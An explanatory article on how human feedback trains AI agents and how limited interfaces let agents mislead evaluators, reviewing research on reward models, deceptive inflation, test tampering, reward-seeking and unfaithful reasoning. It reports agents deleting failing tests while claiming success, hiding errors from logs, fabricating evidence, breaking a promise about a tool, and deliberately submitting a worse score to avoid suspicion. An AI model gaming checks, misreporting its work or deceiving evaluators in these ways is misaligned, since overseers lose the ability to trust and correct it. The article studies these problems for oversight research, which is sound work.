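# Explaining an agent's behaviour to the people who give it feedback

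## How human feedback trains an agent, and what the person sees

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as a program that plays a video game or a language model that edits software or uses a web browser. For many goals nobody can write a formula that scores success, so developers ask people to judge the agent's behaviour and train it on those judgements. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers developed it on games and simulated robots, and it became famous with ChatGPT. It is now one part of what developers call post-training (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In the other parts, developers train the model to imitate example answers and reward it when its output passes automatic checks, such as a program's tests.

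The person who judges the agent, the evaluator, rarely sees everything it did. The evaluator sees its behaviour through an interface, such as a pair of video clips, a chat window with two answers, or a list of changed files above an "approve" button. The evaluator can only react to what the interface shows, and the agent learns from that reaction.

### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training loop with three processes that run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts and a learning algorithm adjusts it to maximise predicted reward. In the second, software selects pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person, who marks one clip as better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. In the third, a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's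 choices, and its predictions serve as the agent's reward.

The reward model is needed because an agent may require thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score. In the 2017 experiments, each clip lasted one or two seconds, contractors took three to five seconds to judge a typical pair, and a task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The loop is much the same for language models, except that the evaluator usually reads two answers to one prompt.

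To turn choices into scores, most reward models use a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores that the reward model gives to two results, and $P(A \succ B)$ is the predicted probability that the evaluator prefers A. In words: the chance that a person picks A depends only on how far A's score lies above B's. With equal scores the prediction is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. (For a clip, $r$ is the sum of the predicted rewards over its steps.)

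Fitting the model means choosing scores that make the evaluators' actual choices likely. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the model gives A a one-point lead, the penalty is about 0.31 when the evaluator picks A and about 1.31 when the evaluator picks B. In the second case, training narrows A's lead and eventually reverses it. The 2017 version also included a 10% chance that an answer is random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

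Adding the same number to every score changes none of this formula's predictions, so a high score means only that an answer is better than the others, not that it is good. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, and that both answers on the screen may be wrong. The formula also has no term for truth or for what the agent did. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, notes that the score stands for whatever the evaluator was judging by. For example, if the evaluator was judging by a confident tone, the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that sound confident.

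Lambert calls the design of interfaces for collecting feedback more an art than a science, because researchers have hardly studied how small changes affect the people using them. For example, he says users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent when it answers too fast. Some of what evaluators express is also lost before training. One early project at the AI company Anthropic let people grade their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced every grade to "A" or "B" for training.

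The last step is to train the agent to score well on the reward model, so if a person approves a mistake by the agent, the agent can learn to repeat it.

### Corrections, step approvals and edits

People can give an agent several kinds of feedback besides comparing finished results. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts feedback partly by what the person intends. People evaluate behaviour with ratings and comparisons, instruct by demonstrating the task or correcting an attempt, and describe by stating rules or constraints. A correction gives the agent more information than a rating, since it implies that the corrected version is better than the original and also supplies that version.

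People can also give feedback on single steps. For a process reward model, annotators label each step of a written chain of reasoning as correct, neutral or incorrect, whereas an outcome label covers only the final answer. In everyday work with a software agent, people give equivalent feedback when they approve a command before it runs, remove an item from a proposed plan, or change the code while the agent is still working on it. *SWE-Touch* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose users edit the code mid-task, describes real collaboration as people watching the output, file changes and test results, and stepping in when they see a need.

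Some feedback changes an agent's behaviour without passing through a reward model. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, a system that lets a user go back to an earlier point in a coding agent's record of steps and branch off from there. In one case, after the user accepted the changes from a branch, the system compared the record before and after. It then wrote itself a reusable instruction to ask the user to confirm the style before building a web page whose look is still undecided. On the next similar project the agent asked first, although its weights had not changed.

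One reason to ask for feedback during the work is that the finished result is hard to judge. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) observes that non-programmers struggle to compare or rate whole pieces of software. Its method takes the user through a series of smaller decisions about what the software should do, and uses the replies to train the agent that asks the questions. The users in training were simulated, so this is weaker evidence about how real non-experts would cope.

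Metz and colleagues raise the possibility that a system may treat silence as agreement when feedback is optional. But when an agent takes hundreds of steps, silence will often just mean that the person did not look.

### Four levels of access

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent deletes the test without finding the bug, then reports that all tests pass.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's language models, includes an automated review of one model's runs on coding tasks that rewarded passing tests. The review flagged tampering with tests in 3.69% of runs. It counted tampering with the evaluation scripts under a separate category, which it flagged in 8.25% of runs. Runs with test tampering passed the final check, and so earned the reward, 47% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs. This kind of check covers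 only the final state of the code, so it cannot distinguish a genuine repair from a shortcut that passes the same tests.

The developer in the example would notice different things depending on their level of access. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels, ordered by distance from the model's computation. Their experiments cover only the two closest levels, so their account of what is lost at the other two rests on argument rather than measurement.

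**Internal computation** consists of the numbers that pass between the network's layers and the causal paths through them. One would look here for what actually led the agent to delete the test. No developer can read this computation directly. Researchers train small classifiers on the activations, or change some activations and check whether the behaviour changes, but they recover only fragments of the computation.

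The **raw reasoning trace** is the text that a model generates before its answer. In the example, the model might write that the date function looks fine, that the cause is unclear, and that removing the test would make the suite pass. An evaluator who reads that far will catch the agent. But the trace can leave out the factor that mattered in the model's computation. Perhaps earlier training rewarded passing test suites by any means, and this appears nowhere in the trace. The trace can also include a tidy reason that played no part in the choice, such as "this test is outdated".

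The next form is the **processed trace**, a summary or filtered version that a provider releases in place of the raw text. Summaries tend to drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, which an evaluator needs to judge how sure the agent was. They may also overstate how coherent the reasoning was, or introduce claims that it never supported. The developer might now read, "Investigated the failing date test and updated the test suite to resolve it." This summary omits the agent's doubt about the cause and describes a deletion as an update.

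The last level is the **user-facing explanation**, which here is the on-screen message "Fixed. All tests pass." The second sentence is literally true, since every test that still exists passes. Li and colleagues point out that the text at this level may serve clarity, company policy or persuasion more than fidelity to the reasoning behind it.

These levels concern the agent's reasoning. A software agent also leaves a record of its actions, and a developer who opens the list of changed files will see the missing test regardless of the summary. But reading the list takes time, which the short message is meant to save. Metz and colleagues describe the general problem: people need abstraction and filtering to follow what an agent did, but both limit how accurately the result describes it.

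During training, an evaluator might compare two runs of the example task. One ends with "Fixed. All tests pass." The other ends with "I narrowed the problem down to the date function but could not repair it; one test still fails." Most people who saw only these final messages would probably choose the first, and the Bradley–Terry fit would then raise its score. If they could also see the changed files, they would probably choose the second.

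### The informed oversight problem

In that example the missing fact was recorded, but the interface didn't show it. In a 2016 post, Paul Christiano, lead author on the 2017 experiments, had described a deeper difficulty that he called the informed oversight problem. An overseer (his word for the evaluator) may lack the information needed to reward an action properly, even when more capable than the agent.

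His example is an agent that people want to train to make original paintings. Whether a painting is original depends on how the agent produced it and which existing works it drew on, and an evaluator who looks only at the canvas cannot see either. General intelligence does not help much, because the evaluator lacks a particular fact. A plagiarised painting then earns the reward meant for an original one. If the agent looked up other paintings while it worked, the evaluator can inspect what it looked at. If the network memorised a painting during training, there may be no lookup to inspect, and the evaluator would need some way to read the network's internal computation.

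Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe the same problem with a novel instead of a painting. The agent copies a book and rewrites it using a simple scheme. A text search finds nothing, although anyone who compared the two books would see the plagiarism at once. They credit Christiano with the general point that some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect.

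Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference on AI alignment, puts this more formally. A strong agent B oversees a weak agent A. A produces an output $y$ and B gives it a reward $B(y)$, but B actually cares about the value $U(y)$. If A cannot foresee any errors in B's estimate of that value, then from A's point of view, maximizing the reward is the same as serving B's interests. However, A may have had thoughts while producing $y$ that B never had. Suppose A solves a Sudoku with many solutions and outputs only part of its grid. B can also solve the puzzle, but it mostly finds different solutions, so it cannot tell whether A's fragment belongs to any complete one.

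Training an agent from human feedback assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike, Krueger and colleagues state this assumption in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The difference in difficulty lets people train agents to do things they could not do themselves. For coding agents, the Qwen Team now argue the reverse, that generating a complex solution has become easy and verifying it reliably is harder. Neither claim holds for every task. A complete Sudoku grid takes a minute to check, while a fragment may take very long, even though both came from the same work.

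Leike and colleagues think that having the agent explain itself often makes the assumption hold, since checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one. In the Sudoku case, A can remove the doubt by showing the full grid. This doesn't work in Arbital's other case, where an agent draws pictures of cats and might be hiding encrypted messages in the faintest details of the image. According to a comment under the entry, a short proof can exist only if the agent did hide a message, so an innocent agent has nothing to show.

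Taylor and colleagues report that Christiano himself suggested training the agent to produce both an action and a report that helps the evaluator judge the action. For a story, the report might list the works it borrows from, and the agent should supply that list even when doing so loses the story its reward. Nobody had worked out what form such reports should take in general, given that they would also have to expose offences the designers never thought of. Rewarding informative reports would also give the agent a reason to choose actions that leave it a lot to report.

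## Feedback quality and what mistaken feedback teaches

The developer who accepts "Fixed. All tests pass." and the evaluator who rewards a plagiarised painting both make the mistake of approving something they would reject if they knew more. An evaluator who sometimes presses the wrong button does less damage, because this adds noise that a developer can reduce by collecting more judgements.

### Measuring feedback quality

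When a task has a right answer, one can check an evaluator's judgements against it. Accuracy is the share of judgements that are correct. The false approval rate is the share of wrong results that the evaluator approves, and the false rejection rate is the share of right results that the evaluator rejects. Accuracy can be high even when the feedback is useless. If an agent is right 90% of the time, an evaluator who approves everything without looking is 90% accurate but approves every error.

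An agent cannot learn anything from an evaluator whose verdict never changes, so it helps to also measure the information in each judgement, in bits. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit about whether the result was right, an automatic "yes" carries none, and a correction can carry more than one.

Metz and colleagues take a broader view. They condensed the many quality terms in the papers they surveyed into seven criteria:

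| Criterion | What it asks | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | Can people communicate what they intend? | Offer several kinds of feedback and see which people choose |
| Ease | How much time and mental effort does it take? | Workload surveys, response times |
| Definiteness | How clearly does the system record the feedback and the person's uncertainty? | Add a confidence slider to the rating |
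| Context independence | How much does the feedback depend on the person, the task or the interface? | Vary the interface and compare the ratings |
| Precision | Do people give the same feedback on the same behaviour? | Ask about the same behaviour twice |
| Unbiasedness | Is the feedback free of systematic error? | Compare it with examples whose correct rating is known |
| Informativeness | How much does it add to what the reward model has learned? | See how far the reward model's uncertainty falls |

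Precision and unbiasedness matter most for mistaken feedback. Random slips lower precision but average out with more data, whereas the reward model learns a bias more exactly as the data grows. As examples of bias, Metz and colleagues mention tendencies to give more positive than negative ratings and to favour long or expert-sounding output. They also point out that bias is hard to measure when human feedback is the only source of reward, because there is nothing to compare the feedback with.

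However, the seven criteria mostly measure how well feedback conveys what an evaluator thinks and wants, so feedback based on a false belief can still meet them. An evaluator who never learns about the deleted test can easily give consistent feedback that expresses exactly what they meant.

### How a worse agent can earn more approval

The effect of false approvals on training follows from a short formula:

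$$\text{approval rate} = (\text{share right} \times \text{approval when right}) + (\text{share wrong} \times \text{approval when wrong})$$

Suppose agent A is correct 70% of the time, and evaluators approve 90% of its correct results and 20% of its wrong ones. Agent B is correct 60% of the time, but its work looks better, so evaluators approve 95% of its correct results and 50% of its wrong ones.

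$$A:\quad 0.70 \times 0.90 + 0.30 \times 0.20 = 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69$$

$$B:\quad 0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.50 = 0.57 + 0.20 = 0.77$$

Training that maximises approval will favour B, the agent that makes more mistakes. The feedback on B is also worse by every measure except false rejections. Evaluators judge A's results correctly 87% of the time and B's 77% of the time. Of the results they approve, 9% are wrong for A and 26% for B. A verdict on A provides about 0.35 bits of information on whether the result was right, and a verdict on B provides about 0.21.

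If evaluators making pairwise comparisons prefer an approved result to a rejected one and otherwise choose at random, they will pick B 54% of the time, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into a lead of 0.16 points. Even a lead this small can shape an agent's behaviour, because reinforcement learning pushes the agent towards whatever the reward model scores higher.

B stays ahead only while evaluators approve more than 30% of its wrong results. If a better interface cut that rate from 50% to 25%, B's overall approval rate would fall to 67% and A would move ahead, although neither agent had changed.

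The formula also gives the gain in approval from each kind of improvement. For A, being right one percentage point more often adds 0.7 points of approval, while having one percentage point more of its errors approved adds 0.3. For B, the gains are 0.45 and 0.40. So once evaluators approve half of an agent's errors, making errors more convincing raises approval almost as much as making fewer of them. Which one the agent learns will depend on which is easier to learn for the task.

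### Rating what the evaluator believes happened

The calculation takes the false approval rate as given. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, explain where false approvals come from. They drop the assumption, made in earlier theory of RLHF, that evaluators see everything the agent does. Under that assumption, enough comparisons reveal how much the evaluator values each possible course of events, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

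In their model, the agent produces a sequence of events $s$, and the evaluator sees only some observations $o$, such as a log file. From these the evaluator forms a belief about what might have happened, and rates the average value of those possibilities:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s')$$

$G(s')$ is the true value of a sequence of events $s'$ to the evaluator, and $B(s' \mid o)$ is the probability the evaluator assigns to $s'$ after seeing $o$. The evaluator chooses between results by the Bradley–Terry formula, using believed values instead of true ones. Ordinary RLHF does not model this belief and treats the choices as if they were about $s$ itself, so the reward model learns the believed value $G_{\text{obs}}$ and the agent maximises it.

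In one of their examples, an agent can try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The agent can add code that discards error messages, and the evaluator sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the agent never tried to install it, or it tried, failed and hid the failure.

For example, suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −4, a hidden failure −5 (since the user now has to find the problem), and no attempt 0. The installation works half the time. When the log is silent, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the agent didn't try, so they assign a silent log an expected value of −1.

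| What the agent does | Real average value | Average value the evaluator believes |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with normal logging | 3 | 3 |
| Installs and discards errors | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Does not try | 0 | −1 |

An agent trained on this feedback will learn to discard errors, even if it has no wish to deceive, because its ratings go up when errors disappear. In this example, honest logging would score higher only if the evaluator were more than 80% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

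Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent looks better because it makes the evaluator overestimate it more than the truly best behaviour would. They also describe a less obvious failure, overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value so that the evaluator will underestimate it less. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

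The second example shows both failures, one when the evaluator trusts an empty log and the other when the evaluator distrusts it. An agent can install NumPy, a Python library. The default log prints only errors, so an empty log can mean that the installation succeeded or that the agent never tried it. The best choice is to install NumPy with default logging. When a simulated evaluator was 90% confident that an empty log meant success, the trained agent skipped the installation. When the evaluator was only 10% confident, the agent switched on a detailed log that the evaluator disliked reading.

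The paper also proves a general theorem for cases where the same events always produce the same observations. If an agent maximises believed value but not true value, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly optimal agent that doesn't maximise believed value. The exception is when the evaluator knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about it. Average believed value then equals average true value, so the agent gains nothing by hiding errors. In the CUDA example, an evaluator who knew that the agent always discards errors would read a log with no errors as a failure. But the agent's behaviour keeps changing during training, and the evaluator would have to keep up with the changes.

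The examples are simple, with a handful of actions and a simulated evaluator. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not average over every possible sequence of events, but they expect real evaluators to do at least as badly as the simulated one. For language-model agents, a bigger omission is that observations in their model depend only on the state of the environment, and never directly on the agent's own account of its work, such as a coding agent's closing message. Lang and colleagues mention a similar case, an AI that manages someone's assets and assures them of gains that never happened, but leave such cases out of the mathematics.

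### Correcting for false beliefs

If developers knew what an evaluator believed the agent had done, they could apply the feedback to that behaviour instead of the real one. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea. It describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be grasping it, and people approved. Their approval was sound evidence that they wanted the ball grasped, but ordinary training applied it to what the hand had actually done.

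Lang and Forré use features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security hole, instead of beliefs about whole sequences of events. Each feature has a true strength, a strength that the evaluator believes it has, and a weight for how much the evaluator cares about it. The rating is the sum of each believed strength times its weight. This also covers evaluators who see everything but don't understand it, such as someone who reads a whole proof and misses the error.

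In one of their examples, the evaluator values validity at 2 and a vulnerability at −5, but misses a vulnerability in a piece of valid code and rates it 2. Other samples, which have no vulnerabilities, show that validity alone is worth 2. An ordinary learner will therefore infer that vulnerabilities don't matter. A learner with the information that the evaluator missed the vulnerability would infer only that this rating is no evidence about vulnerabilities either way.

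In a second, similar sample, the evaluator notices the hole and gives a rating of −3. The learner with a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs can work out the true penalty of −5. The ordinary learner has two samples with the same true features but ratings of 2 and −3. If it averages the ratings, it will estimate the penalty at −2.5, half the true value.

This result is hopeful because evaluators don't have to catch every fault. Roughly, for each kind of fault that can occur, they must sometimes notice it in the material they see, and the learner must know what they believed each time. If they never notice a kind of fault, no amount of feedback will reveal how much they mind it.

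Lang and colleagues gave their learner the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs in four versions of the installation tasks. It found the best action in three of them, though they attribute one of those successes to luck, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. Nobody knows real evaluators' beliefs in this detail, and even a learner that did could not always infer from feedback which behaviour is better. For example, a successful CUDA installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent was set to discard errors, so no comparison can distinguish the two.

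For real systems, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal representations of a large AI model. To imitate the evaluator, developers might prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. If the evaluator only lacks information, developers might train the reward model on just what the evaluator saw, then let it read the full record later. Lang and Forré describe these ideas as preliminary and did not test them. They also assume that a person's values are a simple weighted sum. It's unclear whether prompting a model to think like a person changes its internal representations or only its output.

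### The 2024 study of misled evaluators

The theory shows that training could teach an agent to mislead evaluators. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real people. They used models of about seven billion parameters, small and old by 2026 standards, and had people judge each model's output before and after RLHF without telling them which version produced it.

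In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 evaluators, all native English speakers hired through the freelance site Upwork, could consult the passage and had three minutes per question. Wen and colleagues trained the model with two reward models, a task-specific one that had learned from people's judgements of answers with arguments, and a general one that had learned from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots.

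In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs for difficult algorithmic problems. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests. There wasn't enough human feedback to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests, on average 2.4 per program. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests, on average 34.

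| | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. (An answer of "not sure" counted as a rejection.)

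If correctness stayed constant, the changes in approval and error show which mistakes became more common. In programming, both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all of the new mistakes were false approvals. With the task-specific reward, error rose by 15.6 points but approval by only 6.0. This implies that false approvals rose by about 11 points and false rejections by about 5, so these evaluators also became worse at recognising correct answers.

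Evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so laziness doesn't explain their errors. Error rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so the effect didn't come from a few gullible people either.

Wen and colleagues examined how the models misled evaluators. Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The programming model, after RLHF, wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up reading it and relied on their own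 tests. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its clear layout made the error easy to find.

A control run suggests that the flawed reward was to blame. When the researchers rewarded the models for true correctness instead, correctness rose and false approvals increased much less.

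There are several reasons to be cautious about generalising from this study. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, or perhaps 3,700 words, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Evaluators had three minutes, so they could look up a detail or two but otherwise had to rely on the argument, and they were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF. Wen and colleagues reply that much of the feedback companies use comes from untrained people who spend about a minute on each judgement. That is a fair defence for chatbot ratings, but less so for expert review. The study also lacked a condition in which evaluators saw no argument, which experiments on over-reliance include to find out whether people would do better alone.

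The programming result depends on a reward that came from two easy tests rather than from people, so it isn't very surprising that the model learned to pass easy tests. However, the reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

It is also unclear whether the question-answering model could see the passages it was asked about. The paper's list of training data includes only the question and the answer options in the model's input. If that list is complete, the model could not look up the right answer, so persuasion was the easier way to win approval. But Wen and colleagues also describe the model quoting real fragments of passages, which would be hard without access to them.

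Finally, the interface stopped people from copying code into a chatbot. Evaluators in 2026 would often have AI help, and the models they judge are far more capable. We can't tell from the study which of these changes matters more.

### Models that act on what they think the grader rewards

A model that misleads evaluators may have learned only a few convincing habits, such as citing statistics, or it may have learned a general strategy of working out what evaluators reward and doing that. If developers improve the interface so that it exposes one of these habits, the habit will stop earning approval, but a model with the general strategy may look for misleading behaviour that the new interface doesn't expose.

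In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research tried to measure the general strategy, which they call reward-seeking. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its output) and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. In their experiments, the grader is automated.

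The researchers changed the model's beliefs about what the grader and users prefer by training it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages. They didn't state the grader's preferences in a prompt because models often identify such prompts as possible tests. In the documents used to train one copy of the model, the grader rewards a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The documents for another copy reverse these preferences. If the first copy then writes the compact form 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in favour of the grader's preferences. If the model followed users' preferences instead, the gap would be in the other direction.

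The researchers had to set the grader's preference against another party's. When they changed only one party's preference in early trials, the models assumed that the others wanted the same thing. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party for all three on short Python tasks, but on three other kinds of task the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader.

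The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies this to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while gaps between the other parties changed little.

The researchers then moved from coding style to honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without the tool. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents had described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they had described one that rewards honesty. An early snapshot did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late snapshot broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read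 any documents, so the change in its behaviour came from the belief that honesty would earn reward. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed a similar pattern.

Models that had learned to cheat on tests became more sensitive to the grader. The average gap was 33 points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version of it that rewrote test files to get its code accepted. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

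Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of similar behaviour in other companies' models. In one case that Anthropic reported, a version of its Claude Mythos model obtained the answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was reasoning about what an evaluator would believe, much as in Lang and colleagues' theory, although this is a single episode.

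These experiments are limited as evidence about human feedback because no person judged anything in them. They show that a model can act on beliefs about an automated grader, but a model might have a much vaguer idea of what a human evaluator notices. The o3 evidence comes from one training run without the safety training that a released model would get. The tasks were mostly short, and the increase was smaller and the evidence mixed on two of the four main coding evaluations. The extra training may also have changed more than the intended belief. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so finding no reward-seeking in a new model might just mean that the documents were poor.

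The motive behind the behaviour is uncertain too. A model might value the grader's approval for itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, and the measurement doesn't distinguish these. *Fitness-Seekers*, a blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. Better feedback would not necessarily reveal which motive a model has. When the grader rewards what the developer intended, a model that wants to please the grader can behave identically to one that wants to do the task well, and even a perfectly accurate evaluator would then rate them the same.

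## Faithfulness of an explanation

To tell a reward-seeking model from one whose goal is to do its task well, an evaluator needs to know why the agent acted as it did. The obvious source is the agent's own account, either the reasoning it wrote while acting or the reasons it gives when asked. This account helps only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the behaviour.

An explanation can be unfaithful by containing something false or by leaving out something that mattered. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, used two terms from formal logic to distinguish these failures. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it covers all of the system ("the whole truth"). If the coding agent removes a test and then reports "All tests pass",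 its message is sound but badly incomplete. If it adds "I removed one test because it was outdated", when the test's age had nothing to do with the choice, the message is more complete but less sound.

No written account of a language model's computation can be strictly complete. The network computes many things in parallel, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that describing this step by step always means selecting and compressing. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found that irrelevant filler text before an answer can raise a model's accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, which suggests that a model can do useful computation that its written reasoning doesn't show. In practice, an evaluator needs to know whether the missing part would have changed their judgement.

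### The 2013 recommender study

Kulesza and colleagues wanted to know how sound and complete an explanation must be for people to understand a system. They built a music recommender and gave 17 people up to eight songs each, with explanations on paper. None had a background in computer science.

The recommender worked in two stages. It took five artists that the participant liked, found the 15 most similar listeners among about 200,000 users of the site Last.fm, and picked 20 more artists from their habits. Then 100 decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about features such as tempo and loudness, voted on which of those artists' songs the participant would enjoy. Every participant got a full list of the song features that the system could use. The rest of the explanation came in four versions:

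| Version | Why the system chose the song | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | A sample of the 100 real trees | 15 similar listeners, the system's confidence, a flowchart of the whole process |
| Medium on both | One tree that imitates the 100 | 10 similar listeners, the system's confidence |
| Sound but incomplete | A sample of the 100 real trees | 5 similar listeners |
| Complete but unsound | A rule with a single feature that imitates the 100 | 15 similar listeners, the system's confidence, the flowchart |

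After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the system had recommended it. The understanding score was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, rescaled from 0 to 10.

People given the sound and complete version took three of the top four scores, while most of those given the medium version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the sound and complete version to overload people and the medium version to work best. Soundness alone didn't help much. People who saw the real trees but got an incomplete explanation had some of the worst scores, asked more questions and expressed more doubt.

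The single-feature rule had a different problem because people noticed it. One participant couldn't understand why the system kept using loudness and ignored everything else. The three lowest trust ratings came from this group. But participants were poor at saying what was wrong with an explanation. Their ratings of its accuracy and its coverage differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale, and the group with the unsound but complete version wrongly rated it slightly more sound than complete. Every participant also assumed at some point that the system used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although they had a complete list of its features in front of them.

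Each version in this study had only four or five readers, so one unusually attentive person could change the ranking, and the researchers call the work qualitative. The score also gave credit for describing the recommendation process, which the flowchart laid out for only two of the groups. Participants explained the recommender but did not correct it, so the study measured understanding rather than feedback quality. It is still a good reason not to assume that a moderate simplification must be the best compromise.

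### Matching the mechanism or predicting the behaviour

Kulesza and colleagues made their simplified explanations by training a small decision tree on the outputs of the recommender's 100 real trees. Such a tree can match the recommender's output for most songs and still describe a decision process that the recommender didn't use.

Many researchers consider an explanation good enough if it lets an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. *Self-CTRL* (2026) adopts this view and gives the example of a model that says it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". If this explanation is accurate, a user can tell exactly where the model will refuse too much or too little, even though the explanation doesn't describe how the network recognises the word. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, treat this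 kind of predictability as a special case of faithfulness.

An explanation that predicts an agent's behaviour is only as reliable as the range of cases it has been tested on. When a coding agent is given only easy bugs, "This agent repairs bugs" and "This agent does whatever makes the tests pass" both predict its behaviour perfectly. Only a bug that the agent can't repair will distinguish them.

No test can compare an explanation with a language model's full mechanism, so researchers check what should be true if the explanation is faithful. Each of the four tests below checks something different.

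### Whether the reasoning admits a planted hint

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by adding something likely to influence the model's answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably influenced it, and they check whether its written reasoning (often called its chain of thought) mentions the hint.

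Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and had almost no relation to model size.

How often the model acknowledged a hint in its reasoning depended heavily on the kind of hint. The rate was 79.4% when the prompt said that someone had obtained the answer through unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when it said that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and 35.5% when it said that the model itself had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation. This is unfortunate for human feedback, because evaluators often reveal which answer they expect but rarely give an agent improperly obtained answers.

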